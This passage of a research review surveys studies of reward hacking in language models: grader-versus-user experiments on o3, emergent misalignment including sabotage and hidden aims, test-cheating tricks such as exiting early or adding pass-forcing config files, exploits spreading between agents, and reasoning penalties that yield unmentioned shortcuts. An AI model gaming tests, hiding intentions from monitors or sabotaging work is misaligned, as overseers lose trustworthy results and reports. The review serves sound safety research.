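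Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, trained models further on invented documents that took the grader's preferences for granted. They used about 4,600 documents for each preference, including memos, news articles and academic papers. They did not simply state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might not believe the statement, or might recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI model responding to it, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

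Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader would leave the result ambiguous. If a model learns that its grader likes list comprehensions, a compact Python syntax for building lists, and starts to write more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and when it learned that European Union law favoured comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must favour them too.

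They therefore set the grader against someone else. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, then

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows users has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of about 0. Højmark and colleagues also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU law. They included the law as a control because they expected it to matter least to a model writing code.

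To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

### From an early to a late version of o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader on programming style, though the trend was stronger in some than in others. When neither side was the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. This suggests the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to documents in general.

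In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then couldn't complete its task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The results below come from about 300 runs in each condition.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken, grader rewards completion | Promises broken, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
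|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These results are the best evidence that exploitation can be coherent pursuit of the score. The late version kept its promise in 91 percent of runs when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents described leaders who wanted the task done. Someone who saw only those runs would have thought it trustworthy. Before it saw any documents, the late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate, so the documents mainly made it honest when it expected honesty to be rewarded.

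These figures also show that the two senses of coherence can differ widely. If we treat the runs as repeats of one task, with keeping the promise as the target, the late version's error-incoherence is 13 percent when it believes the grader rewards completion and 91 percent when it believes the grader rewards honesty. Yet in both conditions, it mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded.

Evidence also suggests that learning to exploit rewards can make a model more reward-seeking. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. This version's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had internalised reward hacking less deeply.

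### How far the result extends

The study used unfinished versions of o3, so it doesn't show that the publicly released o3 behaved the same way. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation, so a model might seek reward when it writes code but not in conversation. Their method doesn't show whether a model values its grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training.

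vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 are different models with different training, so this doesn't refute the original finding, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model pursue the score.

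A model whose behaviour follows the grader may still be aiming at something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible. For example, a model might care about passing visible tests, or about being the version that its developers keep. Either motivation could produce a large gap in favour of the grader. These models would also be coherent, but they would behave differently from a reward-seeker when passing the tests or being kept no longer coincided with high reward.

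Evaluators cannot reliably decide between these possibilities by reading a model's reasoning. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of the o3 versions reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of runs, but acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 percent. Some models also recognise the tests. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test, and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. An evaluator might mistake this for loyalty to the user when the model was trying to please the evaluator.

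### Why training might favour a general pursuit of reward

The difference between o3 and Olmo 3 raises the question of which kinds of training make reward-seeking spread. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a qualitative answer. Whether a way of thinking survives training depends on how the behaviour it produces affects reward, and on how likely the model was to think that way before training.

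Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, expresses such arguments mathematically. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

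A simplified calculation shows why the variety of training environments could matter. Suppose training consists of 1,000 episodes divided equally among several environments. Each environment has its own local habit, which earns reward only there and has a starting weight of 1. Reward-seeking earns reward in all of them but is rare at first, with a weight of 0.001. Each episode raises the weights of reward-seeking and of that environment's local habit by 1 percent.

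| Number of environments | Final weight of each local habit | Final weight of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 21,000 | 21 |
| 2 | 145 | 21 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 21 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 21 |

Local habits dominate when there are only one or two environments because they start out ahead, but with five or more, no habit gets enough training to stay ahead. *Physics of RL* found a similar pattern in an earlier toy model, where enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it was at the start. The boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

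If this is right, a narrowly trained agent such as the CoastRunners boat is more likely to have learned a habit specific to its task, and a language model trained on many kinds of task is more likely to pursue the score itself. But for the same reason, variety also encourages useful general skills, such as arithmetic and careful reading, and it encourages the habit of doing what the user asks, as long as graders reward that habit. Reward-seeking has a clear advantage over doing what the user asks only when the grader rewards something else, so the number of faulty graders in training may matter as much as the variety of tasks.

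### What would decide between the two claims

Reward hacking can make an agent's behaviour less consistent across runs if it happens only occasionally, but not if it happens every time. In either case, the agent can still steer towards an outcome. We can be less confident about which outcome that is, because an agent that aims to complete the intended task and one that aims to maximise its reward can both behave well under a sound grader.

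A decisive experiment would apply Højmark and colleagues' method to a finished model that sometimes cheats unprompted, using new tasks and unfamiliar graders. One copy would learn that graders reward a pass however the model gets it, while users want an honest report of failure. The other copy would learn the reverse.

| What drives the exploits | Grader rewards any pass, users want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, users want any pass |
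|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of the score | Exploits often | Exploits rarely |
| Service to users | Exploits rarely | Exploits often |
| A fixed habit or random lapses | Exploits at some rate | Exploits at about the same rate |

If the results matched the first row across many kinds of task, the model's exploitation would be coherent pursuit of the score. The late version of o3 already fits this row, though only in a few kinds of test. If the results matched the last row, evaluators could run each task many times to separate habits from random lapses. A habit would produce the same exploit on the same tasks each time. Lapses would vary from run to run, and only they would support the claim that exploitation is a breakdown of coherence.

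## Whether repairing the grader also repairs the agent

When developers find an exploit, they usually close the loophole and continue training. The three views differ on what this achieves. If the reward was wrong, an agent trained on a correct one should behave correctly. If the grader was too easy to fool, a stronger grader is enough as long as the agent can't fool it too. But if training on a flawed grader leaves a general habit of exploiting, the agent may keep that habit in work the repaired grader doesn't score. Developers would then have to test and correct the agent itself.

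Repairing a grader changes only the rewards in later training, not what the agent has already learned. Suppose a coding agent has learned to shut down the test program before any test can fail. Once developers close that loophole, the trick gets no reward, and further training should make it rarer. But this training acts only on what the agent tries in those tasks, so it may not discourage the agent from using a different loophole. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports, for example, that when the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

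### From cheating on tests to sabotage

The main experiment on this question is reported in Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, from November 2025. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a model several ways to cheat on programming tests. Its code could end the test program early and signal success, return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, or add a configuration file that makes failed tests count as passed. The researchers either described these tricks in the prompt or further trained the model on invented documents describing them. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in real Anthropic coding environments where the tricks worked.

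The model learned to use the tricks, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways no grader had rewarded, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment. It cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to hide its real aims. As a coding agent on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of runs. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, which reviews this work, describes the misalignment as strong and consistent across all the study's evaluations.

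MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved as an agent, so a developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the training had worked.

Three remedies worked: preventing the model from exploiting its graders, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that exploits were acceptable. Prevention worked, so a sound grader protects the agent if developers use it from the start, but we can't infer from this what happens if they repair the grader after the agent has learned to exploit it.

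Later work at Anthropic also points to reward hacking as a cause of wider misconduct. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues report that the starting version of their model, Hacker-Opus, never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks before it learned to hack rewards. They therefore consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the misalignment behind recent security incidents.

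### Why one habit might spread

One explanation is that training changes the character a model adopts, as well as how it handles tests. A model learns from human writing how different kinds of people behave. If its instructions forbid cheating but training rewards it, training favours the character of a rule-breaker, who might also lie or commit sabotage. An obedient character could write the same code if the instructions permitted cheating.

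*Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* argues for an explanation of this kind. It cites experiments in which models that had learned to exploit harmless tasks, such as writing poetry, later fantasised about establishing dictatorships. It considers the effect of permission the best clue to the cause, because permission changes what an exploit implies about the model without changing the exploit.

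Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested a related idea. They propose that a language model has a default character that influences its behaviour everywhere, and local characters that particular prompts bring out. Training should have wide effects if it changes the default character and narrow effects if it changes only a local one. To test this, they trained two small models on four behaviours, including reward hacking, under each of 15 system prompts. For each of the resulting 120 models, they calculated

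narrowness = rate of the behaviour under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Learned behaviour tended to spread less to other prompts when the training prompt's internal representation was further from the default. The average correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. The prompt "You are a helpful assistant" is close to the default, and reward hacking learned under it spread completely. Qwen3-4B exploited 69.0 percent of test tasks under that prompt and 69.5 percent under others.

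Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. They trained a model to respond to a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default, and then taught it to hack under that prompt. Narrowness fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero, which is better evidence of a cause than the correlations. But these tests measured whether the same kind of behaviour appeared under other prompts. They help to explain how a behaviour continues outside the setting where it was trained, but not why cheating on tests should lead to sabotage.

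### A reproduction with weaker effects

The UK's AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic experiment with open models. In *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, with the same three tricks and hard programming problems. When the prompt described the tricks and told the models not to use them, all four learned to exploit the grader under most training settings. When the models knew the tricks only from about 70,000 invented documents, only the two Olmo models learned to exploit the grader.

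The wider misconduct was much less consistent. The results below come from models that had learned the tricks from documents. Each row is a separate training run, and the average covers all the misconduct tests.

| Model and run | Average misconduct rate | Rate of framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
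| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the increase came from the test of whether a model would frame a colleague. To separate the effect of exploiting from that of training in general, Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models in the same way but disabled the exploits. Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more than its comparison model. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear, because its comparison model had also become more prone to misconduct.

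The documents may have caused some of the misbehaviour. Two of the four models misbehaved significantly more after training on them, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect. In a version that combined the documents with a prompt describing the tricks, GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit its grader but misbehaved less than before.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that with only three tricks to learn, a model may memorise them instead of acquiring a general tendency to look for exploits. In an experiment that supports this, a reader deleted all of a trained model's written reasoning and let it continue from there. The model still used an exploit in 20 out of 20 attempts, although it could no longer solve the problem itself. If the model has memorised its exploits, repairing the grader might remove most of the habit. Training on hundreds of different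 flaws would do more to encourage a general tendency.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found no misaligned character after reinforcement learning without the documents. But it also reports that successful exploits remained very rare throughout, so there may have been too few to cause wider effects.

### Permission in the prompt

Inoculation prompting gives a model permission to exploit its grader during training. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that giving this permission, by changing one line of the training prompt, reduced the wider misconduct by 75 to 90 percent, even though the model still exploited its graders almost every time. The exploits had less effect on the model's other behaviour, but the grader was as flawed as before, and so was the agent's work on the tests.

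Results from other experiments are mixed. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a model that was trained on examples of cheating on tests, with prompts that asked for the cheating, and did not learn to cheat. But that model copied demonstrations, whereas a model in reinforcement learning has to find the exploits itself. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt, from a request to exploit the grader to a warning against it. The model learned to exploit under all six. In two of the tests, misconduct was highest under permissive prompts, contrary to Anthropic's result. The misconduct rates were low and varied a lot, so this is weak evidence that permission is harmful.

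In Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, a model trained with permission to exploit its grader still did so in 42.7 percent of responses under an ordinary prompt. Zhao's team measured the exploits themselves, while MacDiarmid and colleagues focused mainly on the misconduct that followed. A developer who uses permission to stop sabotage therefore can't assume that it also stops cheating.

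Permission seems to make exploits easier to see. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with the same three tricks under five instructions taken from Anthropic's study. Forbidding the exploits delayed them and made them slightly less common, but didn't prevent them. The table shows the percentage of exploits that each model openly acknowledged in its written reasoning.

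| Instruction during training | Qwen 14B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please exploit the grader | 98.0 | 98.7 | 91.0 | 99.3 |
| Passing is the only goal | 99.0 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 99.9 |
| No opinion given | 2.0 | 97.7 | 20.3 | 100.0 |
| Do not exploit the grader | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 88.6 |
| Only misaligned AIs do this | 1.0 | 1.7 | 59.3 | 89.9 |

Under the last instruction, Qwen 7B presented 61 percent of its exploits as legitimate, for example as a way to prevent reward hacking. It still identified the exploits as reward hacks when Hu and colleagues asked about them in general terms, but often gave a different answer when they asked about its own code.

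### Suppressing exploits without changing the reward

Zhao and colleagues also tried to stop an agent from exploiting a flawed grader without fixing the flaw. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that accepted any test function the model wrote, as long as the function ran without an error, so the model could get full marks by writing an empty test.

Persona-preserving regularisation trains the model on the flawed reward under a "programmer" prompt, while penalising it if its answers under the default prompt drift from the original model's. An ordinary KL penalty instead limits how much the model can change under the training prompt, which also limits how much it can improve.

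| Training method | Problems solved | Exploit rate, programmer prompt | Exploit rate, prompt forbidding exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| With an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |
| With permission in the prompt | 39.1% | 42.7% | 39.1% |
| With persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

The table gives the percentage of problems solved under the programmer prompt. These figures varied by several points between runs, so the small differences may not mean much. The difference in exploit rates is far too large to be noise.

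The reward was the same in every trained row and always favoured empty tests, yet the regularised model almost never wrote them. This is a problem for the view that the reward is at fault. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made exploits so unlikely that the model rarely tried one, so reinforcement learning had few exploits to reinforce.

The method prevents a model from learning to exploit the grader, but it may not stop a model that already does. The original model never exploited this grader, so staying close to it was safe. Applying the same penalty to a model that already cheated would tend to preserve the cheating, so developers would need to use an earlier version that didn't cheat as the reference. The experiment also involved only one small model and one rather obvious exploit, and a more capable model might find an exploit that the penalty doesn't discourage.

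### Learning an exploit from another agent

An agent may also pick up an exploit without training on the flawed grader. Hu and colleagues teamed models that had learned to cheat with models that hadn't. Each model that hadn't learned to cheat saw three to ten programs that a cheating teammate had written for other tasks, all of which had passed the flawed tests. It then wrote its own program for a new task.

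Given ten examples of the configuration-file trick, Claude Opus 4.7 used an exploit in 84.9 percent of its programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4 percent and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent. Models adopted the trick that ends the test program early much less often, perhaps because it looks unrelated to the task, whereas a configuration file looks like a normal part of a test setup. GPT-5.5 was less resistant when it could revise programs that had failed the tests, adopting the configuration-file trick in up to about a quarter of them.

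The exploit sometimes persisted after the original cheater had left. In these chains, each agent learned only from the previous agent's passing programs. Hu and colleagues show that when exploits are still rare, each step multiplies their share of passing programs by approximately

ℛ = kθ₁ / u₀

Here k is the number of example programs, θ₁ is the chance that an agent cheats successfully when exactly one of them contains an exploit, and u₀ is its chance of passing when none do. If k is 5 and θ₁ is 0.1, then on easy tasks where u₀ is 0.8, ℛ is about 0.6 and the exploit dies out. On hard tasks where u₀ is 0.2, ℛ is 2.5 and the exploit spreads, because few honest solutions dilute it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains grew this way on hard tasks, and the comments justifying the exploit became more persuasive as they did.

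A repaired grader would have stopped these chains, since only passing programs moved on to the next agent. It would not stop them if agents could also see rejected work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave released models programming problems with one wrong test, so that only a forbidden exploit could pass. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7 percent of cases when it worked alone and in 94 percent after it saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

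Correcting the mark helped only partly. In one experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat also cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would help.

These models' weights never changed, so they did not acquire a lasting habit. When GPT-5.6 Luna moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, it cheated 70 percent of the time if it had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent if it hadn't. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

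Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Claude faced the same grader and the same accepted cheat as the other models, so the difference must come from the agent.

### A penalty on the reasoning

Developers might try to repair the agent directly by penalising any sign that it intends to cheat. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's safety work on a recent model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, unrelated to any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

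During training, the model's use of words related to hacking fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes two further findings from the report. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common, and in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

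If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. An evaluator who read only the reasoning could have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

### What falling rates can tell us

In recent tests, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than many others. This change led Cawley (2026) to ask, in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, whether reward hacking was coming to an end. The low rates make it hard to argue that training on imperfect graders always leaves a strong habit of cheating, but they don't show which repair worked, because developers make several at once. Anthropic, for example, reports in its assessment of the security incidents that it is fixing or removing training environments that encourage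 misconduct while expanding its alignment training. Its pre-release tests had not revealed how serious the misalignment was.

Exploitation can also begin without a flawed reward. Models have become more prone to it after training on correctly labelled answers, and the agents in Vaid's experiments began to cheat without any further training. Repairing every grader would not remove these causes. A combination of remedies may still be enough for ordinary purposes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared penalising detected exploits with permitting exploits in the prompt, and its best methods performed about as well as training without the loophole.

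### Separating the two repairs

Researchers could test whether repairing the grader also repairs the agent by training three copies of one model on the same tasks for the same length of time. The first copy would have a sound grader throughout, and the second would have a flawed grader throughout. The third would start with the flawed grader until the model exploited most tasks, then continue with the sound one. The third copy is the crucial one, but Golechha and colleagues' comparison models correspond roughly to the first.

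The researchers would then stop training and give all three copies new tasks, some with the old loophole and others with unfamiliar loopholes. They would also test the copies for unrelated misconduct such as sabotage.

| How the repaired-grader copy compares with the sound-grader copy | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Similar on every test | Repairing the grader repaired the agent |
| Worse only when the old loophole returns | The agent remembers one trick |
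| Worse with unfamiliar loopholes | A general habit of exploiting survived |
| Worse on unrelated misconduct | The harm spread beyond exploiting |

The flawed-grader copy would show how much harm there was to repair. If it behaved no worse than the sound-grader copy on unfamiliar loopholes, there would be no general habit to remove, and the experiment couldn't test whether a repair removes one. The flawed grader should therefore have many different loopholes, so that the agent can't rely on memorising a few tricks.

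Researchers should judge the copies by their behaviour, using hidden tests and records of which files they open, because Google's result shows that written reasoning can be misleading. They should also avoid making the tests obvious, because Golechha and colleagues found that telling a misbehaving model it was under evaluation reduced its misconduct more than telling it to behave well.
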